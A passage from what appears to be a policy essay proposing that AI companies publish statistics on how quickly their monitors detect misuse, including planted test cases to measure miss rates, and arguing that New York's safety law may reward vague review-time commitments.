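- the time from the first relevant request to recognition, and from recognition to each later action, with the slowest cases shown as well as the median;
- the number of cases with no known start date, and the number still under investigation;
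- how many test cases the company's monitors caught, how long they took and how many they missed;
- how soon banned users return, and how soon the company notices;
- the share of restrictions that appeals overturn, and how long appeals take.

The test cases would be the most valuable item, because only they measure what a monitor misses. A company or an outside auditor would plant conversations that imitate misuse, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous content, without telling the reviewers. The tester would know how many tests there were and when each began, which it never knows for real misuse. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if monitors caught all of 100 tests within a week, the true share they miss could still be about 3 per cent, by the same statistical rule that applies to laboratory trials. Real attackers may also behave differently from testers, so even a perfect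 result would somewhat overstate how well the monitors work.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this private, since details of what triggers a review could help people avoid one. Aggregate times reveal much less, and an auditor could inspect the details in confidence. However, New York's law may unintentionally discourage companies from committing to a specific time. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to follow it. A company that promised to review serious flags within a day would risk a penalty for taking two days, but it would be much harder to prove a violation if the company had promised only to act promptly. Regulators could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring every large developer to state a time.

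A company could set a goal for its reviews and publish how often they met it, without revealing anything about any particular user. The IAEA published similar figures for its inspections in its report for 2000.
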